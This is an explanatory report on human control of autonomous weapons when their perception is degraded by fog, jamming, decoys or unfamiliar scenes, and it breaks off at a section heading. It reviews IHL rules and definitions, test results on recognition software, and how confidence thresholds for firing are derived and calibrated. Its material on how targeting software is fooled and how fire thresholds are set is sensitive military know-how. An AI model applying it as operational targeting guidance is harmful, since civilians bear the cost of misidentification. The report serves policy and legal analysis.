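# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons when machine perception is degraded

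## What do distinction, human control and degraded perception mean?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. It relies on sensor data, which is often poor in war because fog and dust blur images, enemies use jamming and deception, and information becomes outdated. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, still requires distinction, meaning that attackers must tell soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. Many governments and campaigners also insist that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. Both demands are harder to meet when perception is degraded, which means that a weapon's sensors, data or recognition software give a less reliable picture than they did in testing.

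### From activation to impact

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure features of its surroundings such as heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. Identifying a target means comparing these measurements with a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack, such as the outline of a tank or the radar signature of a warship. Software does this, or a mechanical trigger in a simple weapon. Selecting means choosing one object that matches, which requires a further rule if several are in view. Engaging means applying force to that object by firing a shot, setting off a charge or flying into it.

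The person who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, which is a description of what to strike, along with an area and a starting time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, explains in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that users do not choose the specific person or object that will trigger a strike, and probably will not know when and where it will happen.

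An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines, the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in striking it. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense. The LUCAS attack drone, which the US military deployed in February 2026, navigates by itself towards a target, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), but would not qualify on that basis alone.

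Militaries generally use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC also reports that investment is moving towards offensive weapons and a wider range of targets. A loitering munition over a road has far more around it that could confuse its sensors than a ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea.

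An autonomous weapon differs from one whose targets a person approves one by one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. With a semi-autonomous weapon, or "human in the loop", the operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. With a human-supervised weapon, or "human on the loop", the machine selects targets while the operator watches and can halt the engagement. With "human out of the loop", the machine selects and engages targets without further intervention. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even if nobody steers it after launch, because a person selected its specific target beforehand.

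These classes are unsettled because, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Much of the international argument takes place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties. Its review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate new rules and extended the talks to 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) conducts those talks and decides by consensus. In Sari's (2026) comparison of the competing definitions, the ICRC's refers to selecting and engaging targets, while the GGE chair's wording adds identifying them, the step that bad sensor data degrades first.

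The hardest borderline case is a group of targets. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair put on record at the GGE's last meeting, on 4 September 2026, how the GGE understood its working characterization. If the people planning an attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation they have identified, it counts as a specific group of targets. If they name only a category and the weapon picks out objects within it, the weapon falls inside the characterization. A munition sent against "armoured vehicles on this road" is therefore autonomous, whereas one sent against a column that an officer has watched forming up arguably is not. The same transcript records that Bangladesh wanted stricter wording, "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each target in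 the group.

### The rules on attacks, and the demand for control

Distinction is the IHL rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least reduce, harm to civilians. All three rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States and some other military powers are not party to. The treaty also has rules for cases of doubt, which are directly relevant when a weapon's perception is degraded.

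According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. An armoured fighting vehicle normally meets both tests by its nature. A truck does not, though it may meet them while an army uses it to carry shells, and a camera cannot detect that use from the truck's shape. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, which in practice means objects that are military by nature. Even with flawless sensors, a match with the target profile is evidence only of what an object looks like, and a human has to judge its legal status.

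States and lawyers differ over when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and therefore over when a commander must judge whether it is lawful. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, because people have no part in selecting the target afterwards. On that view, a commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Weather is at least roughly foreseeable, and so is jamming by an enemy known to have jammers. The commander must therefore consider how well the weapon is likely to perceive as part of the legal judgement before launch, and cannot treat this as a purely technical matter for the manufacturer.

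Meaningful human control requires people to understand and influence a weapon enough that its use of force remains their decision. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the defence website Grounded Curiosity, adds that the user must also understand the environment in which the weapon is used. For example, an operator may know a munition's software thoroughly but not know that the valley below it has filled with fog.

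### How perception degrades

Poor perception can lead to two kinds of error that differ greatly in law. A weapon may fail to recognize a real target, which is a military failure and usually harms no civilians. Or it may match a civilian object to its target profile and strike it. The causes below can produce either error.

The environment is the most familiar cause of degraded perception. Fog, rain, smoke and dust scatter light and reduce contrast, darkness leaves an ordinary camera with little light to record, and trees or buildings hide part of an object. Nobody intends these effects, and forecasts give some warning of them.

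An opponent degrades perception deliberately, looking for whatever the weapon handles worst. Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Spoofing replaces it with a false one, so a drone's navigation system may place it several kilometres from its true position while every reading appears normal. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank with a heater inside, imitates the target profile, and camouflage breaks up a real vehicle's outline so that it no longer matches the profile. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, requires testing to give confidence that they work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

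System faults arise inside the weapon, such as a cracked lens, a sensor that has drifted out of alignment, or a programming error that makes the software mishandle certain inputs. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first version of the US directive, from 2012, listed malfunctions, software coding errors, communications degradation and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of unintended engagements. These causes overlap, and a fault planted by an enemy looks much like an accidental one to the operator.

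Out-of-date data can mislead a weapon even when its sensors work perfectly. A map may predate a refugee camp, or a commander may identify an enemy column on a road at dawn and launch at noon, when the column may have scattered and other vehicles may have taken its place. In the United Nations transcript of the GGE's final session, Ireland's delegate warns that the operator's assessment of a target, or group of targets, degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. Shorter missions and smaller areas would help, but better cameras would not fix the problem, because the error lies in what people believed when they launched.

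Losing the link to the operator only partly counts as degraded perception, because the weapon's sensors and recognition software still work as well as before. But the weapon stops receiving new information, so the data it carries becomes outdated, and the operator loses their view of the scene.

### Poor sight and lost contact

A weapon that perceives badly is easily confused with one that is merely out of contact, partly because a single enemy jammer can cause both problems by blocking satellite navigation and the control radio together. Commanders never want degraded perception, but the prospect of lost contact is a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons at all. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that most current drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. Electronic warfare, terrain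 or distance can cut that link, and many drones then crash or drift off course. A weapon that can finish its task alone avoids this weakness. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Article 36, quotes reporting on munitions whose users had programmed them to attack with no data connection to an operator, a capability summed up as "fire, forget and find".

A poor view and a lost link also need different remedies. If a weapon has a poor view but a working link, it can wait while a person looks at the image, consults another drone or calls off the strike. How much the person adds depends on whether there is a second source, since an operator who sees only the weapon's own video has the same poor view. If the weapon has a clear view but no link, a better sensor doesn't help. Human control then depends on what people set before launch: the permitted targets,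 the boundaries of the area, the time limit, and whether the weapon carries on, flies home or destroys itself when the signal stops.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive gives two options for a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended: end the engagement, or obtain further input from the operator. A weapon with degraded perception and no link to its operator can only end the engagement, and only if it detects that something is wrong. A spoofed or badly confused system may give no sign of a problem.

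### The road in the fog

The following case is invented, but its elements are ordinary. A commander has hours-old reports of enemy armoured vehicles moving along a country road. Civilian trucks use the same road to bring food to a town. The commander launches a loitering munition with a daylight camera, a heat-sensing camera and a target profile for armoured vehicles. It is allowed to search ten kilometres of road for one hour. An operator watches the video over a radio link and can cancel any strike.

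For half an hour the air is clear. The munition passes over several trucks, and the software correctly finds no match. Then fog rolls in from the river and both images lose contrast. A few minutes later the radio link drops, perhaps because of a hill or a jammer. In the terms of US policy, the weapon has now gone from "human on the loop" to "human out of the loop", though the weapon itself has not changed. For the GGE it was autonomous from the start, because the group's characterization depends on what a system can do.

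The software now reports a match on a large, warm shape, the third in a line of slow vehicles. In clear air, the operator could have seen at a glance whether it had tracks or wheels. The munition has fuel for another 15 minutes.

Does a strong target match in fog mean what it meant on the test range? Should the munition hold fire unless the software's confidence exceeds a threshold, and who should set that threshold? How sure does the law require an attacker to be that the target is not a food truck, and whose certainty counts when no human is watching? Does the commander still control this strike, or only the launch that led to it? If the radio link were restored, would an operator looking at the same grey image identify the target any better than the software? What should the lawyers who approved the weapon before it entered service have asked about fog?

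## How do poor sensing conditions make target recognition fail?

In published tests, fog and darkness mostly cause recognition software to miss real targets. The principle of distinction chiefly concerns a different error, mistaking civilian objects for targets. Researchers measure that error less often because many test images contain only one kind of object to find. The clearest evidence that software confuses one object with another comes from tests in which the scene or viewing angle differed from the training data.

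### From a sensor reading to a track

Software usually processes a sensor reading in stages. Detection finds the regions of an image that may hold a target, and classification assigns each region to a category. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar research, defines target recognition by these two steps. Tracking then links detections across frames so the system can follow a single object as it moves. Errors in one stage carry into later ones, since software cannot classify an object it has not detected.

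Fog does its damage before any of this, in the image itself. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, simulate it with a standard formula from atmospheric optics:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the light that a point in the scene would send to the camera in clear air, A is the grey light that the fog scatters into the lens, d is distance, β is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's own light that gets through. The fog adds the same amount of scattered light to a vehicle and the road surface beside it if both are at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times its clear-air value. If half the light gets through at one kilometre, a quarter gets through at two.

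Distant vehicles are also harder to recognise because they cover only a few pixels. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from military recordings in France and Norway. The team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, other institutes and several European defence manufacturers. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. Misses and false alarms both lower this score, and 100% is perfect. On a stricter version of the score, no detector reached 10% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. A purpose-built system should do better, since these detectors had no training on the military images and were sometimes marked down only because the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel. The test did not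 measure whether the detectors could tell civilian vehicles from military ones, because the team merged the two into one class.

Occlusion hides part of an object from the recognition software. For *AegisBench* (2026), Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two authors at an American high school, simulated nine kinds of bad conditions on aerial photographs of people and tested three detectors of different design. Recall, the share of people present that a detector finds, was between 0.75 and 0.89 in clear images and fell to between 0.33 and 0.50 when a semi-transparent layer of flood water covered about two-fifths of the frame. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), which covers heat-sensing cameras, lists large hot objects in front of the target among the conditions that weaken its detector, along with extreme air temperatures that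 change which objects look bright.

Tracking fails when detection fails. Pouladi and colleagues scored tracking as 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and swapped identities) to objects truly present, both totalled across all frames. In one video of a small drone, tracking with a detector trained only on clear images scored a perfect 1.000 in clear air, 0.976 in light fog, 0.265 in moderate fog and 0.000 in the heaviest fog. Broken tracks are particularly dangerous on a road with several vehicles. If the track of an armoured vehicle breaks and resumes on the truck behind it, the software could label the truck "armoured vehicle", even though it had classified both correctly a minute earlier.

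### Missed targets

The most detailed measurements of fog's effects concern drones seen from the ground. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares a detector trained on clear images with one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, testing both on the same images with ten levels of simulated fog added. The table gives average precision, a strict measure that runs from 0 to 1.

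| Fog density (β) | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 (heaviest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

By the third level of fog, at a density of 0.07, the detector trained on clear images had already suffered about 70% of its total loss in performance, and its recall had dropped from 0.919 to 0.382. A manufacturer that tested only in clear air and in thick fog would misjudge where the system stops being useful. However, Levy Birkental and colleagues cite earlier work with the same range of fog densities in which detection of ordinary objects in busy scenes stayed stable. They suggest that fog affected drone detection more because a drone against a plain sky has little contrast to begin with, and fog removes it.

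Darkness impaired detection more in the tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani. When they cut the light to about 4.5% of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. One of the detectors found only 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night photographs taken by drones. Those photographs showed lit city streets, unlike the rescue scenes in the training data, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. Electronic noise in the sensor has a similar effect on infrared images. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), adding random noise lowered a detector's score from 65.5 to 31.2.

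Missed detections can endanger civilians if the system also looks for people near the target, for instance to help a commander judge proportionality. A detector that finds 2 of 759 people at night would show a busy street as almost empty.

### Civilian objects taken for targets

The two fog studies offer little evidence of a large increase in false alarms. Pouladi and colleagues found that precision, the share of detections that are correct, stayed fairly steady while recall fell sharply. Levy Birkental and colleagues found that the false share of detections rose with fog, but this is partly because fewer detections were correct, which raises the false share even if the number of false detections stays the same. Neither study could measure errors of distinction, since drones were the only objects of interest in the images.

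Other conditions produce many false alarms. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated glare from water, false alarms from one detector rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, meaning that nearly half of the objects it reported as people were something else. In infrared images, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) attributes false alarms to cloud edges, sea-surface clutter and man-made objects.

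The categories that recognition software can choose from partly determine what it mistakes for a target. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) examined detectors that search for whatever a user names. In forest images with nobody in them, one detector reported about 21 people per image at a low confidence threshold. For three others, 63% to 79% of the false detections overlapped with belongings on the ground. When the researchers added belongings to the search list, several of the detectors made far fewer of these mistakes. A target profile that describes only armoured vehicles has the same weakness, because the software has no better label for a truck.

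Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, analysed self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), she attributes 50% of them to possible false detections, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist and the driver behind runs into it, and only 10% to missed detections. The fog experiments showed the opposite pattern. Her evidence is indirect because she infers false detections from rear-end collisions. These also make up around 30% of crashes between human drivers, so some of the 50% probably have ordinary causes.

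Even a low error rate can put many civilian objects at risk if they outnumber the targets. Suppose that software recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes only 5% of trucks for them. On a road with 10 armoured vehicles and 190 trucks, it would on average identify 9 armoured vehicles correctly and mistake 9.5 trucks for them, so more than half of its matches would be trucks. The same arithmetic applies to any weapon that searches for rare targets among common civilian objects.

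### Unfamiliar scenes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained and tested in and those it is used in. Examples include fog and a new landscape. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radio echoes, shows the effect of landscape well because it works in any weather and in the dark.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a modern network scored 99.1% on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still scored 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. The images of each vehicle type shared features of the surrounding ground, and these alone were enough to identify most of the vehicles.

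Shaya used a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle to train a network on two simple landscapes and test it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on familiar landscapes to 22.8% on new ones. Removing everything except the vehicle raised accuracy on the new landscapes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data, averaging 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

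Shaya also trained the network with images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images from that angle. The network classified most images of those few as types it had been trained on from that angle. An army is likely to hold more images of enemy armour than of local food trucks. If it has photographed the armour from every angle and the trucks from only a few, this bias would undermine distinction by pushing the software towards classifying trucks as armour. Shaya's newer set contained only civilian vehicles, so the experiment shows how the error arises but doesn't measure how often the network would mistake a truck for a tank.

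When the dataset changes, a detector can miss more targets, and a larger share of its detections can be false. In *SimD3* (2026), one drone detector's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.41 on an unfamiliar set of real images, and its recall fell from 0.58 to 0.25.

### Better training, and more than one sensor

Systematic tests of how image damage affects recognition go back to Hendrycks and Dietterich, who in 2019 published ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary photographs with simulated noise, blur and weather at graded levels of severity. Methods have improved since. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes networks that adjust themselves to the images they receive during use. Across 15 types of damage at medium severity, the method averaged 59.9% accuracy in one configuration and 71.3% in another. In the weaker configuration, accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 76.4% depending on the type of damage.

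Training on degraded images is the most reliable remedy in the fog studies. In the video where tracking had fallen to zero, Pouladi and colleagues raised the score in the heaviest fog to 0.566 by replacing half of the training images with foggy versions. Cleaning up the foggy video with software, without retraining the detector, raised it only to 0.277. Levy Birkental and colleagues found that training on foggy images reduced average precision in clear air by 9.1%. Gains on simulated images may also not carry over to real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on darkened images and raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, but on the real night photographs the retrained detector found 4 people instead of 2.

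Larger models with broader training have not yet solved the problem in radar. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, and found that it relied on the background even more than a network pre-trained on photographs did. Its successor, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), is more stable under the grainy noise typical of radar, but its developers say they have not shown that it is robust to new sensors or resolutions.

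The stronger case for optimism is sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor. Fog that obscures a camera's view barely affects radar, and a heat-sensing camera does not need daylight. Pouladi and colleagues cite research on road vehicles in which fusion improved detection in fog and other weather that was absent from the training data. Fusion could help a lot if the sensors make independent mistakes. Suppose two such sensors each recognise 80% of armoured vehicles and each mistake 10% of trucks for them. A weapon that requires both to agree would recognise 64% of the armoured vehicles and mistake only 1% of the trucks. A weapon that accepts a match from either would recognise 96% of the armoured vehicles but mistake 19% of the trucks. Fusion can therefore protect civilians if the designer accepts more missed targets.

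The argument for sensor fusion is weakest when sensors share a cause of failure, because they can then agree on the same wrong answer. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that fog and light rain hampered both the visual and the thermal cameras at London's Gatwick Airport, which drone sightings closed for 36 hours. Fusion also cannot settle a truck's legal status, which depends on its use.

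Supporters also argue that machines can outperform human observers in poor visibility. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a report for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, quotes a user who says that a person may not see a target that the AI detects from a kilometre away. This claim comes from one side of the war. To test it, researchers would have to show people and software the same night images and count false targets as well as hits.

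### Evidence from Ukraine

Much of the public evidence on automated recognition in battle comes from Ukrainian soldiers and media. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report for a Norwegian engineering magazine, says that pilots usually still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. Jamming is the main reason for this automated terminal guidance. If the pilot picks the target, a person has already classified it and the machine only has to track it, so the most relevant failure is losing the target or switching to another object. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), that such drones can complete a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link to the operator. The regiment is a party to the war, and the analyst's claim is about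 whether missions continue, not whether the drones hit the right object.

Ukraine also uses automated gun turrets against Russian attack drones. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported successful interceptions in October 2026, and NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reported more than a dozen turrets near Kyiv. Both outlets are Ukrainian. Shooting down a jet-powered drone on its final approach is weak evidence that an automated weapon can recognize targets on a road, where civilian vehicles resemble military ones and travel beside them.

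Test results in this war also go out of date. *Researchers* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reported in December that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian electronic warfare. This finding concerns guidance, not target recognition, and a bomb can fly accurately to the wrong place. But it shows how quickly one side can adapt to the other's jamming, so trials against last year's jammers may not predict how a weapon will perform against this year's.

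There are few public figures on how often terminal guidance hits the intended object or how often decoys draw a strike. Cummings notes that militaries do not readily share performance problems, and therefore analyzes cars instead.

### Failures that no one can list in advance

Arthur Holland Michel of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argues that better testing cannot remove all of these errors. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) states that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in its development and testing. War undermines all of these conditions because its environments are harsh, change quickly and contain opponents who interfere on purpose. Battlefields also vary more than any sample of training data can. Some failures are therefore certain to happen, although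 nobody can specify them beforehand, and Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in the institute's announcement of the report (UNIDIR, 2021).

Soldiers can better guard against a recognition error if it appeared in testing. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests show that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers can watch for that mistake. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people, and no test ever produced that result, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. The article also describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which a sensor company's executive said that an algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the demonstration video marked a walking person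 and a tree as identical targets.

Much of what degrades perception is foreseeable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that haze, smoke, rain and darkness have well-documented optical models, so developers can measure their effects before a system enters service. Holland Michel's argument about unforeseeable failures applies better to rare objects and to combinations of conditions, such as wet camouflage netting at dusk under partial jamming, because no test programme can cover them all.

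The record of self-driving cars supports this narrower claim. Cummings reports that designers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. False detections and unexpected actions by other people caused the rest, and these problems emerged only on public roads. Cummings therefore wants governments to build physical test ranges rather than rely on simulation alone. Ranges would expose more failures before deployment, but an enemy can study a weapon after it enters service and create conditions that no range included.

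## How does a confidence gate decide whether a weapon may fire?

A confidence gate lets a weapon engage only when its recognition software's score for a target exceeds a set threshold. Below the threshold, the weapon holds fire, aborts or refers the decision to a person. The gate can stop many errors with low scores but not those with high scores, which became common in recent tests once cloud or sensor noise degraded the images.

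### From score to action

Recognition software first produces a raw number for each category it knows. In many systems a formula called softmax then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw number for category k, and the sum runs over all the categories. If the raw numbers for a vehicle are 4 for "armoured vehicle", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car", softmax gives "armoured vehicle" about 0.94. The largest result usually serves as the confidence score. Because the results must add up to 1, a category scores highly when its raw number is well above the others, even if the object belongs to none of the categories.

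A confidence gate is a kind of selective classifier, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define as a classifier paired with a scoring function. The system outputs the classifier's label if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. A weapon's gate must also check that the label is a permitted target. If trucks are not permitted targets, a score of 0.99 for "truck" should not open the gate.

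How a weapon responds when its confidence falls below the threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. For robots that work beside people, *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists deferring the action, asking for clarification and delaying commitment as possible responses. The equivalents for a loitering munition are aborting, asking an operator, and holding fire while it gathers more sensor data.

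Holding uses up fuel and gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a truck has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the gate at each look, and the gate needs only one pass. Over ten independent looks, the truck's chance of passing at least once would be about 40%. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the score to stay high over several seconds or from several angles.

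A confidence gate that refers doubtful targets to an operator moves them up one level on Amoroso and Tamburrini's (2019) five-level scale of human control, from human supervision to human approval. Attacks on high-scoring targets still go ahead under supervision, so they don't need the operator's approval even when the software is confidently wrong.

When the radio link fails, no operator can respond, so the weapon needs a default action. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tests the effect of the default in a simple simulation, where a robot either acts on its own classification or waits safely. Replacing the wait with driving straight ahead substantially increased collisions and costs, although the confidence scores were the same. For the munition over the road, the corresponding choice is what it does if its last 15 minutes of fuel run out before any vehicle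 passes the confidence gate.

### Deriving the threshold

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits C. K. Chow with formalising in 1970 the trade-off between errors and refusals for a recognition system that can decline to answer and is penalised each time it does. The same reasoning gives a confidence threshold for firing a weapon.

Let p be the probability that the object is a lawful target, W the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of a missed target. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Engaging is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Engaging has the lower expected cost when

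(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A ratio of 4:1 gives 0.80, and 99:1 gives 0.99.

Somebody has to choose the ratio used in the formula by deciding how many escaped armoured vehicles are as bad as one destroyed food truck. That is a moral and legal decision, even if engineers receive it as a number in a settings file. Gaus and colleagues likewise let the user set the penalties for errors and deferrals. As they raised the penalty for an error from half the penalty for deferring to 20 times that penalty, the best setting moved from accepting every prediction to deferring many of them.

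A single threshold also weighs missed targets against mistaken strikes the same way in every situation. Missing a tank that is about to fire on friendly troops is worse than missing one that is driving away, and mistakenly striking a full bus is worse than striking a truck with only a driver. The law may in any case require more certainty than minimizing expected harm would.

The result changes if the weapon can ask an operator. Suppose that asking carries a penalty D, for the delay and the demand on the operator's attention, and that the operator always answers correctly. The weapon should then engage without asking only if (1 − p)W is less than D, or p > 1 − D/W. With W = 19, M = 1 and D = 0.2, it should engage on its own only when p is above about 0.99, ask when p is between 0.20 and 0.99, and hold fire when p is below 0.20.

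If a jammer cuts the link, the weapon can no longer ask its operator, and the threshold for engaging falls back to 0.95. A weapon that only minimised expected loss would therefore fire on weaker evidence because it had lost contact. A commander who finds that unacceptable has to set the higher threshold in advance and apply it whether or not the link works.

### The road in clear air and in fog

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 vehicles use the road in the earlier example and 50 of them are military. In clear air, the system flags 95% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones as targets. In fog, it flags 60% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones.

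| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged, out of 50 | 47.5 | 30 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 950 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 83% | 39% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98.8% | 93.3% |

In fog, most of the vehicles the system flags are civilian. Even in clear air, the military share is below the 95% required if firing on a civilian vehicle is judged 19 times as bad as failing to fire on a military one. To reach 95% while flagging the same number of military vehicles, the system could flag no more than about one in 380 civilian vehicles in clear air, or one in 600 in fog.

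Overall accuracy is a poor basis for a gate, as the last row of the table shows. The system still classifies 93% of vehicles correctly in fog, because most vehicles are civilian and it does not flag most of those. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that may act only with high confidence in its classification. The example assumes that the weapon classifies at least 88% of objects correctly, that 95% of the objects it labels as non-targets really are non-targets, and that it recognises 92% of non-combatants. On the invented road in fog, the system would exceed all three figures, with 93%, 98% and 95%, but 61% of the vehicles it flagged would still be civilian.

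The mix of traffic also changes what a score means. Suppose engineers test the software on a range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and 95% of the vehicles scoring 0.95 turn out to be military. That score is then 19 times as common among military vehicles as among civilian ones. But on the road, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 19 to 1. The two ratios cancel out, so even in perfect visibility, a vehicle that scores 0.95 on the road is as likely to be civilian as military. Engineers can correct the score if they know the traffic mix, but the commander in the example has only reports that are hours old.

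### Calibration and how to measure it

The threshold formula requires a probability, and a confidence score can substitute for one only if it is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard definition, under which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

To check this, researchers sort a system's predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A graph of the two is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the graph into one number:

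ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 80% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 70% of them are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

A low ECE does not make a score useful. Software that gave every vehicle on the road a 5% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of them were, but it could not tell a tank from a truck. ECE is also an average, so it can hide errors in the predictions above the threshold, which are the only ones that lead to a strike. In the example above, every badly calibrated prediction is in the high-confidence bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues recommend measuring the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

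Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were mostly overconfident. One large image classifier had an ECE of 16.53%. They explained that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling was the most effective remedy. It divides all the raw outputs by a single number T, chosen on a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, the vehicle that scored 0.94 above would score 0.74 and keep its label. Temperature scaling cut the large classifier's ECE to 1.26%. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose T came from the same distribution as the images classified later.

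### Does calibration survive a change in conditions?

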